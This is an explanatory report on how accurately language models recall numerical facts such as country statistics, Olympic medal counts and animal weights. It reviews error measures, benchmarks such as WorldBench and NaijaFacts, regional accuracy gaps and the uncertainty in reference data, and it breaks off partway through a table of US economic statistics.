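# How accurately language models know numerical facts about countries, athletes and animals

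## Numerical facts about named things and how errors in them are measured

Many of the questions people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have numerical answers. Examples are what Nigeria's unemployment rate is, how many Olympic medals the American gymnast Jordan Chiles has won, and how much an adult snow leopard weighs. Each question is about an entity (a particular thing, such as Nigeria), and its answer is the value of an attribute (a property of the entity, such as its unemployment rate). A model with a search tool can look up the value, but without search or a supplied document it has to answer from memory, which researchers call closed-book answering.

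People usually ask a model for these figures because it is convenient, since anyone could find them elsewhere. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) gives a more professional reason, which is that statistics are scattered across sources that somebody has to find, clean and merge, and some of them cost money. A model with a good enough memory could supply hundreds of figures in one format, fill gaps in a table, or help to flag entries that look wrong. Models also often include numbers from memory without being asked, for example when writing a paragraph that compares Nigeria with Ghana.

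### How a model comes to hold a number

Language models learn facts such as unemployment rates from text rather than from tables that developers enter. Developers train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. If many passages state Nigeria's unemployment rate in different wordings, the model predicts them better once its parameters produce the right figure after the right words, and it then holds the fact in the sense that it can produce that figure.

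In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. Each invented person had six attributes, such as a birthdate and a university, and no attribute could be worked out from another. The models first learned the overall distribution of values, such as how often each university occurs, but not which person had which value. Their performance then stalled at what the researchers call the "no knowledge" baseline, the best score a model can get from the distribution alone, before the models began to link values to names.

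Earlier research summarised by Zucchet and colleagues explains how the lookup works. An early layer of the network combines the parts of a name into a single representation, later layers use that representation much like a key in a database, and a final step selects the attribute the text calls for. As soon as the models in the experiment had learned facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about individuals who had never appeared in training. The models were tiny and the facts artificial, so the experiment is a better guide to the mechanism than to the behaviour of commercial chatbots. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a model trained on almost no text about a rare antelope will fluently produce a plausible weight for it.

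### Recalling a number and estimating one

That antelope weight would be an estimate, meaning a value that the model produces from related information in its training text when the text did not contain the value itself. Recall means reproducing a value that the text did contain. Buckmann and colleagues give the example of the share of mortgages in arrears in Orange County, California. If that figure never appeared in training, a model might still get close to it from general knowledge of American counties.

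Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *OpenEstimate* to be hard to answer except by estimating. They filtered large public datasets by randomly chosen conditions and computed an average for the remaining records, such as the mean weight of adults with diabetes who are over 40, have high cholesterol and take medication for depression. Anyone with the dataset can compute the true value, but it is unlikely that anyone ever wrote it down.

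With ordinary questions, it is harder to tell whether a model has stored a fact or inferred it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) treat a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They test separately whether the model can recall the fact by asking differently worded questions about it. They use the label "inference without encoding" only for a model that fails on the original passage but answers the questions correctly once it is allowed to reason step by step. Such an answer may come from combining other facts or from an educated guess, and the researchers concede that their test may sometimes miss a stored fact.

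A single answer that is close to correct doesn't show whether a model knew the figure or estimated it. According to the World Bank's *Nigeria’s dichotomy*, unemployment was 4.7% across Western and Central Africa in 2022 and 4.1% in Nigeria in early 2023. A model that had only the regional figure could give it for Nigeria and be off by just 0.6 percentage points. The same method would produce a large error for a country whose unemployment rate is very different from its neighbours'.

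### Scoring one answer

The absolute difference between an answer and the true value is of little use for comparing errors across attributes. An error of 5 is trivial for a country's population but enormous for its unemployment rate. Values can also vary widely within one attribute, as in *AnimalTraits*, a database of animal measurements in which body masses span ten orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore use relative measures of error.

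Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, a test of models on country statistics, use the absolute relative error. For two non-negative numbers a and b, it is

|a − b| / max(a, b)

If the true value is 100, an answer of 120 scores 20/120, or 0.17, and an answer of 80 scores 20/100, or 0.20. The scores differ because the measure depends only on the ratio of the two numbers: 120 is 1.2 times 100, and 100 is 1.25 times 80. Answers of 1,000 and 10 both score 0.9 because each is a factor of ten away from 100. The score cannot exceed 1, which limits how much one very wrong answer can affect an average. However, it also means that a hundredfold mistake scores 0.99, only slightly more than a tenfold one.

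The term "absolute relative error" is not standard. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024), a study of charts with very large value ranges, uses it for the gap divided by the correct value, which is the ordinary percentage error. If the correct value is 100, answers of 120 and 80 both score 0.20, but a tenfold overestimate scores 9 and a tenfold underestimate only 0.9. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that a forecaster who always answers zero has an error of exactly 100%, which can be lower than the error of someone who makes an honest attempt and overshoots.

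Neither version records whether an answer was too high or too low. The signed log error does:

log(estimate / true value)

The logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value is positive for overestimates, negative for underestimates and zero for exact answers. If the true value is 100, the natural logarithm gives an error of +0.18 for an estimate of 120 and −0.22 for an estimate of 80. A tenfold overestimate gives +2.30 and a tenfold underestimate gives −2.30. With base-10 logarithms, these tenfold errors are +1 and −1.

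Many medal counts are zero, which makes errors in them hard to measure. The logarithm of the ratio is undefined when the true value is zero, and the absolute relative error is 1, the worst possible score, whether the model credits an athlete who has no medals with one or with ten. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds one to both numbers before dividing, because it tests models' predictions of how many students complete academic programmes, and about a third of the true counts were zero. With this change, an answer of one medal when the truth is none scores log(2/1), or 0.69, and an answer of ten scores 2.40. Adding one works for counts, but it would hide the differences between shrew weights in kilograms, which are all far smaller than one.

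The absolute relative error of a percentage depends on which share the question asks for. If 99% of a country's people have electricity and a model answers 98%, the error is 0.01. If the question asks for the share without electricity, the same mistake is an answer of 2% when the true value is 1%, and the error is 0.5.

### Getting the order right and the values wrong

Some questions, such as which of several counties has the highest unemployment, depend only on the order of the values. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a model reproduces that order. It ranks the model's answers and the true values separately, then computes how closely the two sets of ranks agree, from 1 for identical order to −1 for exactly reversed order. Buckmann and colleagues chose it as their main measure because a few extreme answers affect ranks far less than they affect values. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues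 (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, use a similar measure, comparing entities in pairs and counting how often a model's numbers put them in the right order.

A model can have a high rank correlation even when its values are far from correct. If a model doubled every country's population, its rank correlation would be 1, but its absolute relative error would be 0.5 on every answer.

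### Random and systematic error

The following example is invented, islands and models alike. Model A's answers scatter around the truth, and model B's are always 20% too high.

| Island | True population | Model A | Absolute relative error | Signed log error | Model B | Absolute relative error | Signed log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aro | 50,000 | 60,000 | 0.17 | +0.18 | 60,000 | 0.17 | +0.18 |
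| Bel | 80,000 | 104,000 | 0.23 | +0.26 | 96,000 | 0.17 | +0.18 |
| Cade | 100,000 | 75,000 | 0.25 | −0.29 | 120,000 | 0.17 | +0.18 |
| Dorn | 200,000 | 170,000 | 0.15 | −0.16 | 240,000 | 0.17 | +0.18 |
| Esk | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 480,000 | 0.17 | +0.18 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | 0.00 | | 0.17 | +0.18 |

The two models have similar absolute relative errors, but B has the higher rank correlation. B scores 1 because it puts all five islands in the correct order, even though it gets none of their populations right. A scores 0.9 because it swaps Bel and Cade.

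The most important difference between the models appears when somebody adds up their answers. The islands have 830,000 people in total. Model A's answers add up to 809,000, which is 2.5% too low, because its overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. Model B's add up to 996,000, which is 20% too high, and the total would still be 20% too high with five thousand islands. Model A's error is random, meaning that it follows no pattern and averages out, while Model B's is systematic, meaning that it goes in one direction and averaging doesn't reduce it. Model B's error is easy to correct, however. Anyone who detects it from a few reliable figures can divide all of B's answers by 1.2, whereas no such correction exists for A.

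It also matters whether the average is over different islands or over repeated guesses about one island. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) applies the "wisdom of crowds" to language models. This technique from social science combines many separate guesses at the same quantity, which removes the error that varies from guess to guess. But if model A gives 75,000 for Cade every time, a hundred repetitions still average to 75,000, because its error, though random across islands, is the same each time for Cade.

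A model can make systematic errors even when its average signed log error is near zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, it may overestimate figures for poor countries and underestimate them for rich ones, or it may show shrinkage, where all its estimates are pulled towards the average.

### Why the true values are uncertain too

All of these measures need a true value. In practice, evaluators score answers against published figures, called reference data. In all three domains, these figures can differ from one another by more than the errors in the invented table.

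Nigeria's official unemployment rate was 33.3% at the end of 2020 and 4.1% at the start of 2023. Most of the fall came from a new definition. Adeniran (2023), head of the country's statistics office, explains the change in *A Press Release on the Nigeria Labour Force Survey*. The old method counted people who worked fewer than 20 hours a week as unemployed. The new one, in line with international standards, counts anyone who worked at least one hour for pay or profit as employed. It also treats subsistence farming separately from commercial farming and drops the upper age limit of 64. The World Bank found a real spike in unemployment during the pandemic, which complicates the comparison.

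Before the switch, two agencies gave very different unemployment rates for the same country. The Outlier's *Which African country has the highest unemployment rate?* set the national office's 33.3% beside the International Labour Organization's estimate of 6%. The figure has kept changing since, and the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, lists 4.3% for the second quarter of 2024. A model that answers 33.3% is repeating an official statistic, but scored against 4.1%, it gets an absolute relative error of 0.88, about the same as for a tenfold mistake.

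If the question names no year, the scorer has to decide which year or years to use. Moayeri and colleagues average the latest three years, mainly so that countries with missing years can stay in the test. Units can also cause scoring errors. Buckmann and colleagues had to work hard to extract numbers from models' answers because the format and units kept changing, and a scorer who reads grams as kilograms gives an exactly correct answer an error of 0.999.

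Medal counts are small whole numbers in official records, but they can change after the Games. Jordan Chiles's count has been in dispute since 2024. She took bronze in the floor exercise at the Paris Olympics after a successful challenge to her score. Five days later the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that the challenge had come four seconds too late, and the medal went to the Romanian gymnast Ana Maria Bărbosu. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, in *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise* (2026), sent the case back because of a newly discovered recording. The parties have asked that no hearing be held before May 2027, according to Reuters' *Gymnastics-Olympic medallist Barbosu suspended for two years for whereabouts failures* (2026). In October the International Olympic Committee (2026) also reallocated diplomas from the 2022 and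 2024 Games because results had changed. If an athlete's count could be either two or three, the difference of one is an error of 0.33.

Errors in animal weights are hard to measure because a species has no single weight. *Health and zoonotic Infections of snow leopards* (Esson, Skerratt and colleagues, 2019) reports averages of 43.1 kg for adult males and 36.0 kg for adult females in one Mongolian mountain range. *Clinical and physiological evaluation of free-ranging snow leopards immobilized with ketamine-xylazine* reports an average of 29.7 kg for 26 free-roaming snow leopards that rescuers had sedated after conflicts with people. That average would have a relative error of 0.31 if scored against the Mongolian males, even though both figures come from real animals.

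Compilations hide this variation by giving one number per species. *A solution to the challenges of interdisciplinary aggregation and use* (Balk, Deck and colleagues, 2022) compared the average body masses in PanTHERIA, a database of mammal traits, with measurements of individual specimens. About 68% of the averages fell outside the range that the specimens supported, though often not by much. Such databases frequently omit the sample size, sex and age behind a figure, so users cannot tell why two databases give different figures. An error of 0.1 on a body mass may therefore come from the database just as easily as from the model.

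### Stand-ins for how much a model has read

To explain why a model is accurate on one entity and poor on another, researchers usually start with coverage, meaning the amount of training text about an entity or about one fact concerning it. If the training text is public, they can count the documents that mention the entity, or the passages where the entity and the correct answer appear together. Searching for a name can miscount mentions, since "Chad" is both a country and a man's name. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of research models and training data, therefore tracks mentions of the entity itself instead of matching its name as a string of letters.

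Most developers of leading models do not release their training text, so researchers estimate how much it covers an entity using a popularity proxy, a measure that should rise and fall with coverage. One common proxy is the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. Calderon and colleagues recorded visit counts for the pages they took their facts from. Lehmann and colleagues used QRank, a ranking that combines page-view statistics for entries in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Another proxy is the number of statements Wikidata holds about the entity.

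Page views measure how much people read about an entity, which can differ from coverage, or how much people have written about it, for instance when an athlete is briefly in the news. Such a proxy also gives one value for the whole entity, although coverage can differ greatly between its attributes. Text about a famous gymnast may mention her medals thousands of times and her height hardly ever.

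Lehmann and colleagues note that popularity often goes with size. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is the highest mountain. A model that assumed that more famous mountains are taller would put many of them in the right order without knowing any elevations. To separate that shortcut from knowledge, they built a set of comparisons in which the more popular entity had the larger value exactly half the time.

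## Country statistics checked against official data

Country statistics are convenient for testing a model's memory because official agencies publish the same figures for almost every country. An evaluator can ask one question 200 times, changing only the country's name, and compare each answer with the published value. Moayeri and colleagues did this for WorldBench in late 2023, with 20 models released that year. Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The study is still worth describing in full because it measured the size of each error, whereas most newer tests only count correct answers.

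### How WorldBench works

The test uses 11 World Bank indicators: population, GDP, GDP per person employed, unemployment, maternal mortality, women's share of seats in parliament, education spending, access to electricity, agricultural land, carbon dioxide emissions per person, and the share of energy from renewable sources. Each has data for about 202 countries, which makes 2,225 questions per model and 44,500 across all models.

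Averages over all 20 models mostly reflect small models. Fifteen were open models, such as versions of Meta's Llama 2, with at most 14 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023. The other five were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, and Cohere's Command with and without web search.

Every prompt contained an instruction to give only the number, a worked example using Switzerland's figure, and the question. A program then extracted a number from the reply, usually the first one, and converted words such as "million". It found a number in 88.9% of replies. Moayeri and colleagues checked 945 extracted numbers by hand, and 98.7% matched what the model had written. Among 825 answers with errors above 0.85, 93.7% matched, so the program may have caused about one in sixteen of these errors. The researchers left out replies without a usable number, so a model could improve its score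 by declining hard questions.

Replacing the three-year average used as the reference value with the figure for a single year between 2018 and 2022 changed the reference value by 5.6% on average. The change was 1.8% for population, 9.1% for unemployment and 10.3% for women in parliament. A model that gave an official unemployment rate from the wrong year could therefore easily get an error of 0.1.

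### Errors by region, income and indicator

The mean absolute relative error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. An error of 0.316 means an answer is off by a factor of about 1.5, and 0.461 means a factor of about 1.9. Errors also rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones.

The gap is wider when measured by medians than by means, and the table gives both for 19 of the models. Moayeri and colleagues left GPT-4 out of this comparison to save money, so the means are slightly higher than those above.

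| Group of countries | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.325 | 0.190 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.331 | 0.227 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.390 | 0.326 |
| South Asia | 0.425 | 0.363 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.429 | 0.373 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.439 | 0.394 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| High income | 0.356 | 0.250 |
| Upper middle income | 0.393 | 0.326 |
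| Lower middle income | 0.444 | 0.405 |
| Low income | 0.497 | 0.498 |

The World Bank's North America region contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, and large errors on Bermuda raise the region's mean error. The typical error for North America was much smaller than the mean, while for Sub-Saharan Africa the two were about the same.

The mean error varied by a factor of nearly three between countries. The 15 countries with the lowest errors all have high incomes, and 13 of them are European, while the 15 with the highest errors all have low incomes.

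High-income countries had the lowest error in 95% of the models, and low-income countries had the highest in 90%. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error of any region in 75% of the models. In every model, the error for the best and worst regions differed by at least 0.1. Even meaningless groups would differ somewhat, so the researchers also sorted countries into groups at random. The gaps between the real groups were almost always far larger.

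Errors varied as much between indicators as between countries. Averaged over all models, the error exceeded 30% on nine of the 11 indicators, but the lowest error for any model was 3.6% on population and 5.8% on access to electricity. Across all the indicators, no model had an average error below 19%, and most were near 40%. Testing one of the better models on a few population figures would therefore give far too good an impression of its accuracy on the other indicators.

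### How the test itself affects the gap

Part of the regional gap came from the worked example in the prompt. Moayeri and colleagues retested the open models after replacing Switzerland's figures in the example with Mali's. The error for Sub-Saharan Africa fell from 0.515 to 0.466 and the error for North America rose from 0.346 to 0.379, which cut the gap between them by about half, from 0.169 to 0.087. Sub-Saharan Africa was also no longer the worst region, since both East Asia and Pacific and the Middle East and North Africa had higher mean errors.

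The researchers call the change slight and suggest that outliers may affect its size, because the medians moved less. But in their data the median gap also shrank by a third, from 0.305 to 0.204. When unsure, these small models seem to have given answers close to the number they had just seen. A Swiss example would then help with rich countries and hurt with poor ones. The gap did not disappear with Mali's figures, so the example explains only part of it.

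The way the test scores errors may also explain part of the regional gaps. Carbon dioxide emissions, renewable energy and unemployment contributed most to these gaps. Many African countries emit well under one tonne of carbon dioxide per person. If the true figure is 0.2 tonnes and a model answers 0.4, the error is 0.5, but being wrong by the same 0.2 tonnes for a country that emits 8 tonnes per person gives an error of 0.02. Access to electricity is at or near 100% in almost every rich country, so a model can score well on those countries without having learned anything about them individually.

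### Web search and invented citations

Cohere's Command model had a mean error of 0.416 when answering from memory and 0.231 when it could search the web. Web search also reduced the gap in error between the country income groups where it did best and worst from 0.15 to 0.02, about what random groups of countries would produce. This result comes from a single 2023 model, and 0.231 is still a large error given that the correct figures are on the World Bank's website.

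More recently, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested nine models on questions whose correct answer is a list of three to ten facts from a Wikipedia table. Giving the models the page that contained the answer raised their scores by 34 to 65 points out of 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7, while the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, reached only 37.6 even with the page. The experiment supplied the right page, which a real search tool would have to find.

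A model can cite a source without consulting it. The WorldBench prompt asked for a number alone, but models sometimes added a citation, and these answers were no more accurate than those without one. The researchers checked the 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank against the World Bank's data and found a mean error of 0.465. In one reply, the number was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten. In another, it was wrong for the year cited but close to the World Bank's figure for the following year, so at least some of these citations may accompany real data that the model had partly learned.

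### Getting places in the right order

Models of the same period could rank places much better than WorldBench's errors might suggest. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as population density. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, address and nearby places, and asked for a rating relative to all other inhabited places on Earth. GPT-4 Turbo rated population density at 9.5 for an address in midtown Manhattan.

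The researchers compared the ratings with real data using Spearman's rank correlation. The best correlations were 0.89 for average temperature, 0.85 for infant mortality, 0.84 for both population density and rainfall, 0.82 for light at night, and 0.78 for the share of land that is built up. They gave the models no examples and no extra training for the task. Temperature is probably the easiest of these, since the coordinates include latitude.

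These correlations are compatible with the large errors in WorldBench because many quantities vary enormously between countries. Maternal mortality ranges from fewer than 5 deaths per 100,000 births in several European countries to around 1,000 in the worst-affected African countries. An answer wrong by a factor of two still puts a country in roughly the right part of that range. Unemployment rates mostly lie between 2% and 25%, so the same relative error could move a country past half the others. If a model ranks places well by infant mortality, that is therefore little reason to trust its ranking by unemployment, let alone its unemployment figures.

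Manvi and colleagues also found that different models overrated and underrated many of the same places. Such errors are systematic, so averaging several models' answers would not remove them. On topics with no correct answer, such as how attractive or moral the residents are, the models tended to give lower ratings to poorer places, including most of Africa. These ratings had rank correlations of up to 0.70 with infant survival. A model's general impression of how prosperous a place is may affect any rating it gives that place. If so, it could also affect the model's estimate of a statistic it has not stored.

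### Has the gap narrowed in newer models?

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to WorldBench. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, and the researchers asked eight models each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They took the correct answers from official sources. Claude Opus 5, itself one of the eight models, marked each answer as right or wrong, allowing for rounding.

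On questions in English, the models averaged 20% correct for Nigeria, 49% for the UK and 50% for the US. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the UK and US questions but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones, a gap of roughly 40 to 50 points. The other five models did worse on all three countries, and the published averages imply a smaller gap for them, of about 17 to 25 points. Both groups were right between two and three times as often about the UK and US as about Nigeria.

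Nigeria is not unusual. Afolabi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about each of the 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of the questions on politics and 96% of those on culture, but only 26% of the 5,358 on statistics. A test limited to capitals, leaders and landmarks would have made its knowledge of Africa look excellent. Across all three subjects, its scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco.

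The comparison between Nigeria and the two rich countries has some weaknesses. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from one survey report, so a model that had learned that report well would have done far better. Some questions are also easier to guess for rich countries. Eight of the UK answers and nine of the US ones come from an international programme that monitors water and sanitation, whose figures for rich countries tend to be close to 100%. This probably adds to the 40-point gap but is unlikely to account for all of it.

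Tests of other kinds of facts also show regional gaps. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about notable events in 22 countries between 2015 and April 2025. The models scored at least 20 points lower on twelve of the countries than on the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the lowest-scoring countries included the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The largest gap was still 40 points for events before 2023, which all the models' training text could have covered. The figures for some countries are rough because they are based on few questions. For example, only 31 of the English questions about the Congo concern events before 2023.

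*ListQA* tested 34 models, many of them from 2026. They scored lowest on questions about Africa and Asia and highest on those about South and North America, with Europe close behind. This order held across model families and sizes. The questions cover subjects such as sport, films and politics, and 78% concern North America, so a model's overall score mostly reflects its knowledge of that continent.

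Hung (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*. Hung asked four models for 18 statistics about AI policy, research and skills, such as how many AI-related laws a country had passed, and counted answers within 10% of the published value as correct. All four models did better on poorer countries than on richer ones. Africa had the highest share of correct answers, at 35.1%, followed by the Americas at 30.2%, Asia at 28.1%, Europe at 24.4% and Oceania at 23.5%.

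The choice of statistics probably explains much of this. Most countries passed no AI law in 2023, so a model that answers zero is usually right about a country with little AI activity. Some of the hardest questions also applied almost only to rich countries. One was about the total computing power used to train a country's AI models, and only 22 countries had data for it. Accuracy in that question's category was 1.8%. But Africa stayed ahead when Hung adjusted for the subject of the question, so those questions cannot fully explain its lead. A regional gap measured on one set of statistics may shrink or reverse on another.

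Models have become more accurate on average, but there is no sign in these tests that the regional gap has narrowed. In *NaijaFacts*, the strongest models had the widest gap in points, but all the models were tested at the same time, so this is only indirect evidence of a trend. None of the newer tests reuses WorldBench's questions and its measure of error, so models' answers for African countries could have moved much closer to the truth without raising the share marked correct. For example, a country's true fertility rate might be 4.8 births per woman, with an older model answering 3.0 and a newer one 5.1. Their absolute relative errors are 0.38 and 0.06, but a strict marker would count both answers as wrong.

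### Press freedom: errors with a direction

Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models’ Underestimation of Press Freedom*, looked at whether models' answers were too high or too low. They compared answers from six models (versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon) with the 2024 World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders gives 180 countries a score out of 100, with higher scores for a freer press.

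The researchers gave each model the index's own questionnaire of 117 multiple-choice questions for every country, rather than asking for the published scores, and calculated scores from the answers in nearly the same way as the organisation does. The study therefore tests the models' judgement of each country more than their memory of a number. The published scores are also judgements, by journalists, researchers and other experts, and there is no independent measurement to show whether the experts or the models are right.

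All six models rated most countries as less free than the index did. The share of countries rated too low ranged from 71% for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT, although the paper's abstract gives 93% as the maximum. On average, DeepSeek's scores were 5.6 points below the index and ChatGPT's were 16.8 points below it.

The models also underrated free countries more than unfree ones. To measure this, Loaiza and colleagues fitted a straight line to the differences:

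model's score − index score = α + β × index score

If β were zero, the models would underrate every country by the same amount. Over all six models it was −0.251, so two countries that are 40 points apart on the index are only about 30 points apart in the models' scores. The effect was weakest in DeepSeek (β = −0.177) and strongest in Falcon (β = −0.674). On Falcon's fitted line, a country at 30 on the index scores about 31, but a country at 90 scores only about 50. The researchers attribute this shrinkage to free countries publishing more criticism of their own press conditions.

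Five of the six models also rated the country where their developer is based higher than their other ratings would predict. The difference was 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 9.2 for Qwen (both China), 9.5 for Gemini and 8.1 for ChatGPT (both United States), and 1.9 for Falcon (United Arab Emirates). For Mistral and France, the paper describes the effect as negative in one place and reports a weak positive coefficient in another. DeepSeek rated China almost 20 points above the index, although it rated most countries below it. Gemini and Falcon rated China too low, so the models do not all overrate it.

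The developer's country seems to make little difference to a model's accuracy on ordinary statistics. In *NaijaFacts*, the three American models did not consistently do better on US questions than on UK ones, scoring 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher. Hung found no difference in overall error rates between Western and Chinese models. A home advantage may be more likely when a question leaves room for opinion, as the press-freedom questionnaire does, but the evidence for this is limited to one study of six models.

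### Why the cause is hard to establish

This kind of audit can reliably show that a model's figures are worse for Chad than for France. It is much less useful for explaining why, because the two countries differ in many ways, including wealth, languages, the amount of text about them, and the quality of their official statistics.

Moayeri and colleagues suspect that coverage in training text, the usual explanation, plays a large role, but their correlations are inconclusive. Errors were somewhat lower in countries with higher GDP per person employed (a correlation of −0.40), but the correlations with total GDP and population were only −0.19 and −0.14. They also point out that the World Bank publishes figures for every country, and that its data was probably in many models' training text.

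For the events in *TiEBe*, by contrast, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GDP and 0.15 with population. News coverage may follow the size of a country's economy more closely than tables of statistics do, though a comparison between a set of 22 countries and one of about 200 is hard to interpret. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models' estimates were more accurate for countries with higher incomes and more internet users, but neither factor explained more than 27% of the variation in error between countries.

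Afolabi and colleagues argue that a country's prominence online cannot explain the gap they found, because the models did equally well on the US and the UK even though there is far more text about the US. This doesn't seem to follow, because both countries have enormous amounts of text about them, and extra coverage may stop helping long before that point. They propose instead that the form of the data matters. Nigeria's figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, and training text is mostly ordinary prose. This is plausible, and it fits an earlier test they cite, LocalBench, in which models got 56.8% of narrative questions about American counties right but less than 15.5% of numerical ones. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the form of the data.

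The researchers had more success in ruling out language as the main cause of the errors. Accuracy on Nigerian statistics fell from 20% in English to 11% in Yorùbá, but the models were usually wrong even in English. Letting them answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than 2 points, which shows only that translating the answer isn't the obstacle. The researchers conclude that the models do not know the facts, but a model may have stored a fact that it fails to recall, as Calderon and colleagues' distinction between encoding and recall implies.

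Old training text may also explain the models' errors. The models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census than on those about its 2024 survey, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because only three questions concerned the census.

Some of the measured error may also come from the reference data, as with Nigeria's old and new unemployment rates. Afolabi and colleagues found that World Bank and national survey figures differ even for fertility rates, and had to choose one source for each statistic. If such differences are more common for poor countries, a model could reproduce published figures equally well for every region and still appear less accurate about Africa.

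The web search test in WorldBench comes closest to an experiment among these audits, because the same model answered with and without access to documents. The income gap almost vanished with search, which suggests that the model struggled to recall figures for poor countries rather than to understand the questions. The result cannot show whether the missing figures were rare in the training text, present in a form that the model learned badly, or stored but hard to retrieve. To tell which, researchers need to count how often a particular fact appears in the training text, or control that text themselves.

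WorldBench's published averages also leave open whether models made unemployment in Africa too high or too low.

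## How answers depend on the date: old values, revised figures and the distant past

Mount Everest has almost the same height in every text that mentions it, but agencies publish a new unemployment rate every month or quarter. A model's training text can therefore contain dozens of rates for one country, all but the latest out of date. Many passages also leave out the date. A news article may say only that unemployment has risen to 6.2%, which was clear to its readers on the day but is ambiguous among texts from many years.

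The most common value in a model's training text may not be the newest, because reports, textbooks and copied web pages repeat old figures for years, while the latest figure starts with the fewest mentions. If a question names no year, the model may therefore answer with a common value instead of a recent one. A model also cannot recall figures published after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing.

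Even figures for a past date can change. A statistics agency publishes a first estimate of GDP growth soon after a quarter ends and revises it as more data come in. Economists call each published version a vintage. In *Total Recall?*, a study published by the US Federal Reserve, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) point out that a passage about GDP does not always make clear which vintage it refers to.

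### Were the models' country figures out of date?

In their WorldBench test, Moayeri and colleagues asked 20 models from 2023 questions that named no year, then scored the same answers against the official figures for different years. Thirteen of the models had their lowest error against the 2021 figures, even though some figures for 2022 were already available. In the most extreme case, a model's error rose from 0.50 against the 2021 figures to 0.54 against those for 2022.

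Outdated figures can explain only a small part of the models' errors. Population figures for 2018 differed by 3.7% from the average for 2020 to 2022, and unemployment rates differed by 14%, while most models had average errors near 40%.

Some of the rise in average error between 2021 and 2022 may also come from missing data rather than outdated answers. The World Bank had no 2022 figures for five of the 11 indicators, including access to electricity, which was one of the easier ones. Leaving out an easy indicator raises the average error.

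### Does it help to name the year?

Moayeri and colleagues also named a year in the question, either 2021 or 2016, and scored the answers from 19 of the models against that year's figures. Asking for 2021 reduced the mean error by 0.02 to 0.05 in six of the seven world regions and raised it slightly in North America. In most regions, asking for 2016 gave nearly the same errors as naming no year.

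Part of the improvement for 2021 probably came from the scoring, since many models' answers were closest to the 2021 figures even when the question named no year. The gap in mean error between low-income and high-income countries was 0.14 without a year, 0.13 for 2021 and 0.15 for 2016, so ambiguity about the year does not explain why the models did worse on poor countries.

Naming the year is still better because it settles which value is correct. But it can only help if the model has stored separate values for separate dates. Tests on US statistics, which have far more coverage than those of most countries, show how well models can recall the value for a given date.

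### US statistics back to the 1940s

Crane and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024 with a knowledge cutoff in April 2024, without web search. They asked for four US statistics for every quarter back to the 1940s: the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the previous year, and annualised quarterly growth in real GDP and in industrial production. They told the model to reason step by step and then give the fully revised figure as a single number. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers because the model's replies varied.

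The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points. To calculate it, the researchers squared the errors, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large errors count more than they would in an ordinary average.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
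| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

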